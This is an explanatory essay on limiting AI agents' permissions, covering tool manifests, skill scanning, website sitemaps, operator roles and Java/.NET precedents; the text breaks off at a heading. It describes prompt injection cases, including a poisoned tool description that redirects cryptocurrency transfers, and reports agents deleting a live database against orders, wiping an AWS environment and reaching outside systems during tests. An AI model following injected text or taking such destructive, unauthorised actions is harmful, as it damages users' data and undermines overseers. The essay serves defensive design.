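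One can also object that this problem is not new. Tsai and Bagdasarian themselves write that fixed rules cause trouble in any multi-purpose system, including a file system. A command line can start any program on a computer, and nobody expects its developer to know why a user starts one. Companies have the same problem with employees' permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies settled for giving people the permissions of their role because nobody could issue new ones for every task.

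People often give a program more access than it needs even when they know its purpose. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automation scripts), which found that 99.8% were over-privileged. Whoever wrote each script could have worked out what access it needed. Knowing a program's purpose is still necessary for limiting its access to what it needs.

Agents make it easier for a stranger to exploit excess access. An accountant with access to all of a company's files wouldn't normally copy them to a public website because of instructions in a supplier's invoice, but an agent might. A command line doesn't read its users' email, so it doesn't encounter instructions there. The risk that organisations accepted when they gave employees broad roles is therefore a poor guide to the risk of giving an agent the same role.

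### Can developers rule out some actions for every task?

A developer who cannot list the legitimate behaviour may still be able to identify behaviour that is never legitimate. In the formula, this means removing from P any permissions that belong to no N(t). Parkinson and colleagues include such a limit in their proposal, a "ceiling" that applies to every task. It can forbid a single operation, such as deleting a repository, or prevent a session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and an external communication channel. In the GitHub attack, the second kind of ceiling would have stopped the agent from publishing the private material without anyone having to predict the user's request.

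Few actions are illegitimate in every task a general-purpose agent might be given. Some users want to delete a repository, for example. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that moving private code into a public repository can be legitimate work, and that their ceiling would block it unless the owner approved an exception. A ban on an agent changing its own access policy is easier to defend, since a task that needed the change could wait for a person to make it. Such prohibitions are worth having because they still apply when every guess about the task is wrong, but they leave most actions undecided, including nearly all payments, emails and file edits.

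Developers could instead write rules that depend on the user's intention. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes a system called CSAgent, in which developers write these rules for each application before anyone uses it, with help from a language model. No model then has to invent a policy at run time, which avoids one source of error. This seems workable for an application with a modest number of functions, because its developer can think through the reasons for calling each one. The developer still cannot supply the intention itself, which has to come from the user's request. When a call breaks a rule, CSAgent can either ask the user to decide or give the agent guidance so that it can continue.

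### What a model's developer can know without knowing the task

A developer can learn how its model tends to go wrong, even though it does not see the user's repositories or requests. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. In each of its 544 scenarios, several tools could complete the task. Six of the 11 agents tested used more privilege than they needed in more than 30% of the scenarios. Some chose the powerful tool at once, and others turned to it after a weaker tool failed temporarily. Further training reduced this overuse of privilege considerably. The tests were all simulated, and the researchers had made sure that a weaker tool was always enough.

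Agent software can also influence which tools a model chooses. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege level to its description. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so the models were responding to the content. But on most models, the label mainly delayed use of the powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios that a model completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

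That leaves almost half the scenarios without a safe completion, even in the best case. Knowing how a model fails helps its developer reduce how often it misuses excess permissions, and gives others a reason to keep the excess small. But that knowledge isn't enough to determine which permissions are excess for a given user at a given time.

### What each kind of developer knows

Model developers know how their model behaves across a wide range of tests, including how often it follows injected instructions or chooses a powerful tool. They usually don't know which tools someone will connect, what data those tools can access or what the current user wants.

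Developers of agent software know how the agent loop works, which tools load by default, where a check must sit so that the model cannot bypass it, and which settings would disable that check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers limit permissions to the current task, and that deployers adapt those limits to their own setting. Developers can build the mechanism for limiting permissions, but they cannot specify the permissions for each task at release, because the task doesn't exist yet and somebody else may connect the accounts later.

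Tool developers have kept more of their old knowledge than other developers have. A tool is still a fixed program, so its developer can declare what it does in a manifest and others can check the code. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did such a check in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanning 2,562 MCP servers for sensitive operations. But a tool's developer doesn't know why an agent is calling it, or how much of an account the user is willing to expose. GitHub knows what each of its tools does, but it leaves the scope of the token to whoever sets up the server, who should, according to its installation instructions, "enable the permissions that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools".

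## What can developers of tools and agent software still declare?

The developer of an MCP server could list the permissions the server needs in a manifest, as an Android developer does for an app, but the MCP standard doesn't include one. The standard defines how agent software and servers exchange messages, and leaves access policy and user consent to the agent software. Many servers run on the user's computer as part of the agent and inherit the agent's rights, so a server that looks up places on a map may also be able to read the user's private keys.

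### A manifest for MCP servers

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, supply both a manifest and a sandbox that enforces it. To build the manifest's vocabulary, they collected 16 uses of AI agents from published papers and matched each to the nearest Android permissions. They dropped permissions that only make sense on a phone, such as reading body sensors, and merged others that overlapped. They then added items that desktop programs need, such as environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and other secrets. The resulting vocabulary has 18 entries, which Bühler and colleagues call capabilities:

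| Group | Capabilities |
| --- | --- |
| Files | Read; write; delete |
| System | Read environment variables; set them; run commands; manage processes |
| Network | Make outgoing connections; accept incoming ones; use Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera; microphone; speaker; screen capture |
| Other | Location; notifications; read the clipboard; write to it |

These capabilities are deliberately general, because the developer of a file server knows that it reads files but not which files a given user will want it to read. AgentBound therefore prompts the user to narrow each capability when the agent starts the server. Suppose an agent writes documentation for a code project, using one server to handle files and another to fetch web pages. The file server's manifest lists reading and writing, and the user grants read access to the code and write access to the README file. The web server's manifest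 lists outgoing connections, and the user supplies the address of the site with the background documentation. If a server only contacts one address, its developer can put that address in the manifest so that users don't have to enter it. If the agent requests something outside the manifest, such as environment variables for the file server, AgentBound aborts the run.

AgentBound enforces the result by running each server in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the computer's files and network. The container starts with no permissions. AgentBound adds the approved directories and environment variables, and sets a firewall to block traffic to any address the user has not approved. The server's code doesn't have to change. The prototype controls files, environment variables and network access in detail, but not yet devices such as cameras. Simply connecting a device to the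 container would give all-or-nothing access to it.

The container adds little delay once a server is running. In tests of four common operations, it added 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine. Starting a server took up to a few hundred milliseconds longer, but agents usually start a server once and then call it many times.

### Can a model write the manifest?

There are thousands of MCP servers, and their developers have not written manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them. One model reads a server's code and documentation and lists the capabilities it needs, with a reason for each. It does this five times, and a stronger model merges the drafts, consulting the code where necessary. The software rejects any capability that is outside the vocabulary or lacks a reason. The researchers generated manifests for 296 of the most popular servers,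 once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's for comparison, for about $99 in total.

They then posted the generated manifests on the GitHub pages of 96 of these projects and asked the developers to check them. About 71 never answered. Of the 25 who did, 17 accepted the manifest as correct and complete, four rejected it as inaccurate, and four were still discussing it when the researchers reported their results. The published accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 of the 21 who had reached a verdict. Even if these 21 developers were typical, a sample this small is compatible with a true accuracy of about 60% to 92%. Developers who answer an unsolicited request may also not be typical.

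In all the corrections that Bühler and colleagues describe, developers asked for less access. One developer pointed out that his server didn't need to read files, because it only contacted web services. Another wanted access to environment variables limited to the ones the server used. AgentBound would prompt the user about specific variables at start-up, but someone reading only the manifest would not know which ones mattered. Some developers also suggested marking capabilities as required or optional, so that users could refuse the optional ones without breaking the server.

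No developer reported a missing capability. But when two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the same 96 servers, they found 23 capabilities that the models had omitted and six that the models had added needlessly. The omissions may have been on servers whose developers never replied, or some developers may have approved a manifest without checking it closely. The generated and handwritten manifests matched exactly for 28 of the 48 servers. Bühler and colleagues report an accuracy of about 96%, but that figure counts every capability on every server as a separate decision, including many easy ones, such as whether a database tool needs Bluetooth.

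Permissions left out of a manifest soon show up as broken features, as they do on Android. But even a perfect manifest may permit a great deal. Of the 296 generated manifests, 83% included outgoing connections and 74% included reading files, so at least 57% included both. A server with both capabilities could read a private file and send it to a stranger. The protection comes mostly from the directories and addresses that somebody approves when the server starts, and the server's developer usually cannot choose these.

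### What the container stopped

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks on eight of them, stopped some of the attacks on a ninth, and failed on the other five.

AgentBound blocked requests from a tampered Google Maps server in one of its successful tests. The attacker had written a second internet address into the code as a series of character codes to make it hard to notice, and the server tried to send its requests there. These requests failed because AgentBound allowed connections only to Google's own address.

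The manifest in this test came from the server's honest version. A dishonest developer could have listed the attacker's address there, leaving the user to notice it. The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the test servers, and one researcher approved the permissions during the tests. The results therefore assume a careful user.

One attack that AgentBound failed to stop used a server that tells the time. The server's tool description instructed the agent to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer to another address. The agent would read this and then make the transfer through a different, legitimate server that had permission to do so. Bühler and colleagues concede that AgentBound cannot stop misuse that stays within the declared permissions. It also cannot stop attacks that exploit faults in a server's own logic, as when a database tool lets an attacker insert commands into its queries.

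### What MCP servers do without declarations

Without manifests, researchers have to infer a server's needs from its code. Li and colleagues scanned 2,562 MCP servers and found network calls in 1,438 (56%), calls to system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 1,237 (48%), file operations in 613 (24%) and direct memory operations in 25 (1%). One server that publishes blog posts could run system commands and copy files without restriction.

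These figures don't show how many servers had excessive access. The scan counted every server that contained a sensitive call, including those that needed it, such as a weather server that has to use the network. The share of servers that use files is also uncertain. Li and colleagues found file operations in 24% of servers, while the AgentBound models classified 74% of the popular servers as needing to read files. The two studies used different servers and methods, which may explain the gap. Developers could settle such questions for their own servers by publishing a manifest.

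But a server's manifest doesn't control who can use the server. Suppose a server logs in once to a company's Slack workspace with a powerful credential and uses that credential for every call it receives. Its manifest might correctly list one network address and one secret. The server is still what Hardy calls a confused deputy, because it doesn't check who is calling, so any program that can reach it can post to Slack.

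Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this problem caller identity confusion and looked for it in 6,137 MCP servers. Their tool traces the code from the point where an incoming request starts to run it to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or sending data, and checks whether the server authorises the request along the way. When the code alone doesn't show this, the tool runs the server and sends it test calls. On a sample of 100 projects, it found just over 90% of the authorisation checks.

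They classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. The percentages in their detailed breakdown imply that they classified only about 5,400 servers, in which case the insecure share would be about 53%. The insecure servers fall into three overlapping groups:

| Behaviour | Servers |
| --- | --- |
| Checks at run time, but incompletely or inconsistently | 1,639 |
| Never checks authorisation | 1,279 |
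| Authorises once and reuses the result for later calls | 242 |

Authorising once, as the Slack server does, was therefore less common than either having no check or applying one unevenly. Popular projects were no safer, as about 65% of the classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were insecure.

None of this matters unless an attacker can send calls to the server. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can, and their count doesn't show how many servers are reachable from outside. A server that accepts calls only from one agent on one laptop is much less exposed than one on a company network. Still, in a separate examination of 87 widely used MCP projects, they found flaws in eight that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Other people had already reported some of these flaws.

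Huang and colleagues blame the servers' developers, not the MCP standard. The standard lets a server reuse an earlier authorisation but doesn't require it to tie that authorisation to a particular caller. Only the developer can build that restriction into the server, though an operator can reduce the danger by limiting who can connect.

### Skills that include instructions as well as code

Agent skills are harder to describe in a manifest than MCP servers, because much of a skill consists of written instructions. Wu and colleagues describe a published skill called "deep-work", which records and charts periods of concentrated work. Its instructions also include sending the report to someone on Telegram and collecting details of the user's computer and command history. A user who asks only for the chart has no reason to expect either of these actions.

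To find such actions, Wu and colleagues built a tool called SkillScope. It works in four steps:

1. It maps every action that the skill can cause, including the steps in its instructions and the operations in its scripts.
2. A language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose. It keeps any action that doesn't fit, or whose legitimacy depends on the user's request.
3. For each route through the map that leads to a suspect action, a model writes a user request that should trigger it.
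4. SkillScope runs the skill on that request twice in a sandbox, once as written and once with the suspect action removed. A model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it.

The researchers labelled 200 skills by hand to test the method. SkillScope flagged 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 others.

SkillScope can also repair a skill by adding a condition to the suspect action. The "deep-work" skill might then send its report to Telegram only if the user asked for it. On the 95 skills that SkillScope correctly flagged, these conditions reduced the number of over-privileged actions, counted separately for each task, from 472 to 54. The repaired skills still completed all 249 legitimate tasks in the test. When the researchers deleted the suspect actions instead, only 144 tasks succeeded, because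 many of the actions were legitimate for some requests.

Wu and colleagues found 6,590 over-privileged skills in public marketplaces. The excess privileges came from the written instructions in 5,541 of them and from the scripts in 1,498, with 449 counted in both groups. Running the scripts in a container would not prevent many of these cases, because the instructions can direct the agent to use tools it already has.

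The repairs have a similar weakness. SkillScope writes its conditions into the skill's instructions, so they work only if the model follows them. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the 54 remaining cases to agents that overlooked a condition among the surrounding text, and others to scripts that the tool couldn't separate cleanly.

A developer could write these conditions before publishing a skill. The developer of "deep-work" knows that sending the report is optional and could have the skill send it only when the user asks. That wouldn't help with a malicious developer, but a marketplace could run a tool like SkillScope on every new version. SkillScope's analysis and repair used an average of about 47,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per skill, and the marketplace could reuse the result for everyone who installs that version.

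### What a website's developer can contribute

A browser agent can use a service without a dedicated tool by opening its website in the user's logged-in session and clicking, so no tool developer has listed what the agent can do there. But the website's own developers know which requests place an order, delete a message or change a password.

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, propose that websites publish this information in a file called an agent sitemap, at a standard address where software could find it automatically. Each entry matches a type of HTTP message to a named action. For Amazon, one entry would match the message that submits an order to the action "PlaceOrder" and indicate where on the checkout page to find the total.

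Policies then refer to these names. Meng and colleagues expect website developers to write a library of policies, though a company's administrators or trusted third parties could do so too. One policy might allow the agent to view the shopping cart, and another might allow an order only below a maximum amount. If a user asks the agent to check the cart and buy its contents for under $50, the process runs as follows:

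1. A language model works out which websites the task needs. It sees only the user's request, so text on a web page cannot influence it.
2. For each website, a model selects the smallest set of policies that covers the task and fills in any values, here a maximum of $50.
3. The user reviews the selection and can change it.
4. A browser extension checks each HTTP message against the approved policies and blocks those they don't allow.

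The message that places an order on Amazon doesn't contain the total, so the extension has to read it from the checkout page beforehand to enforce the purchase limit. An agent could also get around the limit by buying two carts at $49 each, so ceLLMate can count orders and allow only one.

In tests, the models selected and filled in policies with over 94% accuracy. With suitable policies, ceLLMate blocked the prompt injection attacks in the WASP benchmark and added between 7.25% and 15% to the time taken. The researchers built their GitLab sitemap, which covers 51 operations, by hand. They compare the effort to writing API documentation and think software could do much of it.

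Meng and colleagues compare the sitemap to three things that websites already maintain: robots.txt files, which tell web crawlers which pages to avoid; content security policies, which limit what a page may load; and OAuth scopes, which define what an outside application may do with an account. The comparison makes the proposal seem practical, but it doesn't show that websites will adopt it. Where a sitemap is missing an entry or contains a mistake, ceLLMate gives no more protection than browsers do today. The website must also update the sitemap as its pages change.

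A website owner's interests may also differ from the user's. Meng and colleagues argue that website owners want to protect their users and attract more, which is plausible for security, but a shop has less reason to offer a policy that stops an agent from adding recommended products. In the researchers' example for Amazon, the list of outside addresses that the agent's browser may contact includes Amazon's advertising system. Letting third parties write policies would help, since they could use the website's description of its actions without accepting the owner's view of what an agent should do.

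ceLLMate checks whether a message is allowed, but it doesn't track where the contents came from. An agent with permission to comment on a GitLab issue could therefore put private information in the comment.

### The most a tool can do, and what a task needs

A developer can declare an upper limit on what a tool can do. If a weather server has permission to contact only one address, a sandbox can block every other connection, whatever the model outputs. The limit is the same for every task, so nobody has to predict what the user will want.

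A manifest doesn't settle whether the agent should use the tool for the current task, because it has to cover every task the tool supports. Each manifest also covers only one tool. The developers of a file server and a web server can each describe their own program correctly, but neither knows that an agent will use the file server to read a private document and the web server to send it elsewhere.

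Developers can narrow this gap by leaving blanks for other people to fill in. AgentBound's manifests leave the directory blank, ceLLMate's purchase policy leaves the amount blank, and SkillScope's conditions depend on the user's request. A developer who knows the tool well can choose useful settings to leave blank, such as the spending limit for a shop or the one folder a file server may access, but the right values depend on whose accounts the agent uses and what the user has asked for.

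## What do operators know that developers do not, and how well do they use it?

AgentBound's manifests leave the directory blank because the developer of a file server has never seen the computer it will run on, while the operator has. Suppose a hospital connects an agent to its databases so that it can book appointments. One database holds invented patient records for testing, and another holds real ones. Both have the same tables and accept the same commands, so the agent's developer cannot tell them apart, but the hospital's IT staff know which is which. They also know that nobody needs to see a patient's test results to book an appointment.

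The operator also has a stronger reason than the developer to be careful. If the agent deletes the wrong records, the hospital loses its own data and has to answer to its patients. But the hospital also wants the agent to start work soon, and every refused tool call delays that.

Operators already control staff and ordinary programs through accounts, credentials and firewalls, and they can use all three on an agent.

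### An account for the agent

An agent has to act under either its own account or its user's. Microsoft reports in its July 2026 guidance on agents that teams often fail to decide which. After an accident, their logs may record which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call or under what role.

Microsoft recommends a separate account for each agent, with a named human owner and a written purpose. The operator can then suspend the agent without locking out a person, and can tell the agent's actions from its user's in the logs. If several agents share one password, the operator loses both advantages.

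The operator then assigns roles to the account, which are bundles of permissions. Microsoft suggests limiting each role to about one job, such as drafting a support ticket, and keeping reading separate from writing. But roles tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it only has to find problems. When the team later wants the agent to fix them too, it grants more write access than the fixes need because redesigning the role would take longer. Microsoft calls this a common pattern, though it gives no count.

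The operator can also see combinations of access that a tool's developer can't. Microsoft advises operators to analyse an agent's total access across all its connections, because several roles that are reasonable individually can together grant access that nobody meant to allow.

### The user's rights, the agent's rights or the overlap

The easiest way to connect an agent is to pass it the user's own token. The agent then has everything the user has, and the services it contacts cannot tell the two apart. Red Hat, which sells software for running programs in containers, built a demonstration of an alternative. Each agent has its own scope, set by the operator, and may use only what falls within both that scope and the user's rights:

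```
effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions
```

One user in the demonstration, Bob, has access to the finance and admin departments. He delegates to a summarising agent whose scope is finance and engineering. The results for five documents are:

| Document | Bob alone | The agent's own scope | Bob through the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering roadmap | No | Yes | No |
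| Quarterly financial report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admin policies | Yes | No | No |
| HR guidelines | No | No | No |
| All-hands summary (public) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that borrowed Bob's identity would have all the access in the "Bob alone" column, including admin policies that a finance summary doesn't need. An agent that used only its own account would have the access in the next column, and it would become a confused deputy if Bob asked it for the engineering roadmap, which he has no right to read. Limiting the agent to the access that appears in both columns prevents both problems.

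The rule extends to sub-agents. When one agent hands work to another, the new token records the previous agent and the user behind it, and the policy engine allows only the permissions that everyone in the chain shares. If Alice, who has engineering and finance access, uses the summarising agent, and that agent consults a reviewer with engineering and admin access, the request gets only engineering access. The service that receives the request can read the whole chain from the token. The agents don't check permissions, so the operator can deploy the same agent twice with different scopes without changing its code.

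The overlap can still give an agent more access than its task needs. If Bob asks only for a summary of the all-hands document, the agent can also read the financial report. The demonstration also refuses any request not made on behalf of a user, so an agent that checks for failed backups at night would need a different way to get access. Red Hat has not published measurements of how the method performs in a real organisation, where somebody would have to keep every user's and every agent's rights up to date.

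### Credentials that expire

A stolen permanent token works until somebody notices and cancels it. Operators can shorten that period. Parkinson and colleagues point out that GitHub already lets an application obtain tokens that expire after one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's account stable and making extra rights temporary, so the agent returns to a minimal role when a job ends. It also warns that temporary access without an automatic expiry tends to become permanent.

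Expiry gives little protection while the credential is valid, because an agent that follows an injected instruction can disclose a file in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose limiting how much extra access an agent can hold, as well as for how long. The owner sets a small baseline that the agent always has and an outer envelope that it can't exceed. Between the two, the agent can take out leases on extra permissions, which it pays for from a budget that refills over time. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is:

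```
cost per minute = s × (sum of the weights of the extra permissions)

weights:  read 1, write 3, administer 9
s:        1.5 or 3, rising as the session nears a forbidden combination
```

The system forbids the combination used in the GitHub attack: untrusted text, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. A session with one of these has s = 1.5, and a session with two has s = 3. The system refuses the third at any price, even after the leases on the first two have expired, because the agent may still retain what it read.

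In one example, an agent with access to public issues, which are untrusted text, has to repair a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository also opens an outside channel, so reading and writing together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent leased both for 20 minutes at the start, it would spend 240 units. If it read for six minutes and then added write access for six more, at a slightly raised combined price of 14 units a minute, it would spend 9 + 84 = 93 units and hold write access for six minutes instead of 20.

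Parkinson and colleagues also simulated an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtained read access to eight private repositories before the budget stopped it, and held each for 11 to 18 minutes. The ban on the combination, not the budget, prevented publication. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested the scheme with real agents. The scheme also gives operators more work, since somebody has to choose the weights and budget and label the sensitive repositories. The operator is the right party to do the labeling, but may not want to.

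### Network allowlists

A network allowlist lists the addresses that a machine may contact, and a firewall outside the agent blocks the rest. Operators are well placed to write one because they know which services their business uses. An agent that only reconciles invoices may need just the accounting system and the bank's interface. An injected instruction to send the invoices to a stranger's server would then fail even if nobody recognised it as an attack.

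The list works on addresses, so it can't stop an agent from misusing a service it has to reach. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the agent read private code from GitHub and published it on GitHub. An operator who allowed GitHub for ordinary work would have allowed both steps. The operator would also have needed a narrower credential.

### When operators wrote policies for ordinary programs

Java and Microsoft's .NET once let the people who ran a program decide in detail what its code could do, but their makers withdrew these controls.

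The Java Security Manager began as a sandbox for applets, small programs that a browser downloaded from websites. From Java 1.2 it could restrict any Java program. All code started out untrusted, and a policy file granted permissions to particular pieces of it. A rule to let a reporting program read sales data looked like this:

```
grant codeBase "file:/apps/report.jar" {
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/data/sales/-", "read";
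};
```

When the program tried to open a file, Java's own library called the Security Manager, which checked the permissions of every piece of code in the chain of calls that had led to the request. If the reporting program called a charting library that needed to read a font file, the charting library needed permission to read it, and normally the reporting program did too.

Java is an imperfect precedent for operator-written policy, because different parties wrote its policy files. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal to retire the Security Manager, describes users granting the permissions, but a few products, such as Elasticsearch, came with policy files from their developers. Either way, someone who only wanted to confine a program's reading to one directory also had to list every other sensitive operation it performed, such as writing files or opening connections, because Java blocked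 whatever the file left out. Few developers documented what their code needed. The easy alternative was to grant `AllPermission`, which allowed everything.

*JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024), the proposal that disabled the Security Manager from Java 24, reports that only a tiny number of applications turned it on. In Mullan and Buckley's experience, most of those granted all permissions to their code. To support it, more than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges to keep working. The Security Manager was also withdrawn for reasons unrelated to who wrote the policy. Checks were slow, browsers had stopped running applets, and many newer attacks used malicious data that it could not block.

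.NET's version, Code Access Security, gave the job more clearly to administrators. When .NET loaded an assembly (a compiled program or library), it collected evidence such as the publisher's signature and whether the assembly came from the local disk or the network. The administrator's rules used this evidence to sort assemblies into groups, each with a set of permissions. Separate rules covered the organisation, the machine, the user and the running application, and an assembly received only the permissions that all of them allowed. As in Java, .NET then checked every assembly in the chain of calls.

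These rules often produced surprising results. A Microsoft engineer explained in *Security Policy in the v4 CLR* that people would write a program, test it on their own machine and share it with colleagues, none of whom could run it. This happened because code from the office network received fewer permissions than local code. Simple Talk, a site for database and .NET developers, reports that having to define the right groups and permission sets for each machine discouraged many administrators from using the system. MSDN Magazine (2009), Microsoft's magazine for programmers, called the system "powerful but difficult to use and even more difficult to get right".

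Microsoft removed the machine-wide policy in .NET Framework 4. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes in Code Access Security* explains that the permissions remained, but that the application that loaded the code now set them. Later versions of .NET don't support Code Access Security, and Microsoft's *Code Access Security Policy Compatibility and Migration* advises against relying on it to contain code of unknown origin.

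Both systems relied on knowledge that operators didn't have. An administrator knows that the sales data is confidential, but not which internal functions a charting library calls. Mullan and Buckley instead recommend containers and operating-system sandboxes, which they say are widely adopted and relatively easy to use. These tools still restrict access to files and networks, but they apply the restrictions to the whole program, so the operator can write rules about directories and addresses without studying its code.

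An operator who has to approve each argument of an agent's 40 tools will probably allow everything, as Java's users did. The same operator can reasonably say that the agent may use the test database but not the live one.

### How much access operators grant in practice

People who argue that operators grant too much access often cite two figures: 99.8% of GitHub workflows are over-privileged, and cloud accounts use 1% of their permissions. Neither figure is about AI agents, and both measure something narrower than they seem to.

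The first comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories, with data up to July 2021. The people who wrote these scripts were mostly software developers, but they were acting as operators when they set a workflow's access to their own repository. GitHub gave every workflow permission to read and write the repository's code unless its file contained a line that changed this. Only about 900 files, or 0.2%, had such a line, and 62% of those set the access to read-only.

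The researchers did not check whether each workflow had a reason to write, and some surely did. They found the repositories by searching for activity by GitHub's automation account, which favours workflows that change something. The true share with too much access is therefore lower than 99.8%, by an unknown amount. The figure is better evidence of how much defaults matter. GitLab, a competing service, gave workflows in its own repositories no write access to code until somebody configured it. GitHub's default determined access for almost everyone, even though each repository's owner could have overruled it with one line.

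Permission-setting habits have improved a little. In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin compared 18,938 workflows from popular, active repositories at two dates. The share that specified no permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024, while the share that set permissions separately for each job, as GitHub recommends, rose from 6.3% to 9.5%. The earlier figure of 99.8% came from a different sample, so the difference between it and 84.7% does not show a trend.

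The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on more than 500 risk assessments and recommends Microsoft's own product for managing permissions. Microsoft's counting method makes a low figure likely. The main cloud platforms together offered over 40,000 permissions, and more than half of the accounts in the report were "super admins", which had all permissions on all resources. An administrator who held all 40,000 and used 400 of them would be using 1%. More than 60% of accounts had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Abandoned accounts are dangerous, but the remedy is to delete them rather than narrow their roles.

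Other vendor estimates, including a later one from Microsoft, are similarly low. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* puts the share of granted permissions that are used at 2%. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* reports an estimate of 5.3% across all users and roles from Permiso, another security company. Permiso also found that products for checking the security of cloud accounts used only 11% of the permissions their customers had granted them. An unused permission isn't always a mistake. For example, a right to restore backups may go unused for years and still be necessary. Even so, it is hard to believe that the accounts in these reports needed anywhere near as many permissions as they had.

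Microsoft's remedy is to trim permissions to match past activity. This suits a program that does the same thing every night better than a general-purpose agent, because the permissions an agent used last month reflect last month's tasks. Parkinson and colleagues would use audits to propose changes to the baseline when an agent keeps leasing the same permission, but they leave the decision to the owner, since frequent use doesn't make it safe for the agent to hold that permission all the time.

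### Who set the permission, and who knew it was wrong?

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit, a service that hosts software and provides an agent to build it from users' descriptions. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He later recovered the data.

Lemkin knew that the database was live and that nothing should touch it, but he could only instruct the model to leave it alone. Replit had set the permissions, which let an agent working on the development version of an application write to the production database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote publicly that the deletion should never have been possible, and announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically. He also promised a mode in which users could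 plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin had the knowledge of an operator but not the controls, which only Replit, as the developer, could supply.

The case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is more disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let Kiro make changes to a system in December, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. A 13-hour interruption followed. According to the newspaper, AWS treated such tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions, and the engineers had not needed approval from a second person, which such changes normally required.

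Amazon published a reply saying that the disruption affected one service, which customers use to analyse their costs, in one region. It blamed a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual change. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report that a second incident had affected AWS.

The two accounts agree that Kiro worked with an engineer's permissions and that those permissions were too broad, but they differ over how much blame the agent deserves. AWS had set the permissions and knew what the role was supposed to allow. It had also developed the agent, so no outside developer withheld anything it needed. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same damage, but the agent is still relevant because a person might have hesitated before deleting a working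 environment. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review access to production, which suggests that the old check had not covered this case.

In its 2026 evaluations, Anthropic worked with an outside partner to test its models' ability to attack computer systems. A misunderstanding between the two companies left test machines connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during such tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

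Anthropic knew better than anyone what its models might do with an outside connection, and whoever configured the machines could have known that the connection existed, but apparently nobody knew both. A network allowlist that blocked everything by default would have contained the models regardless of what either company believed about the other's work. Somebody could also have taken a few seconds before the tests began to try reaching an outside address from one of the machines, a check that doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of the agreement.

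## Can access be decided task by task, by a user or by a model?

An operator sets up an agent's account before anyone gives the agent a task, so the account has to cover every task the operator expects. The decision about access can also wait until the user makes a request, which developers and operators haven't seen when they set permissions. The user can then approve the agent's actions one at a time, or a language model can read the request and work out which permissions it requires.

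### Asking the user

Before running a tool call, the agent software can pause and show the user the tool and arguments the model has requested. The user can allow the call once, refuse it or choose "always allow", after which the software stops prompting. The user knows the task, and the prompt shows a specific command or recipient instead of a broad category such as network access.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Options, Not Clicks* that agent software often applies a user's "always allow" to a whole MCP tool, whatever the arguments. A user who chooses it so that an agent can read source code may also be letting the agent read passwords later with the same tool. Some software lets users limit the rule to one project, but this only controls when the rule applies. An agent working in that project can still use the tool to search the rest of the disk.

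Phones have asked users similar questions for years. Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that repeated confirmation can tire users and lead them to grant too much access. They cite research including a 2012 study by Felt and others of how well Android users noticed and understood permissions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, the most quoted figure for coding agents. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%.

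### Does a high approval rate mean that users are careless?

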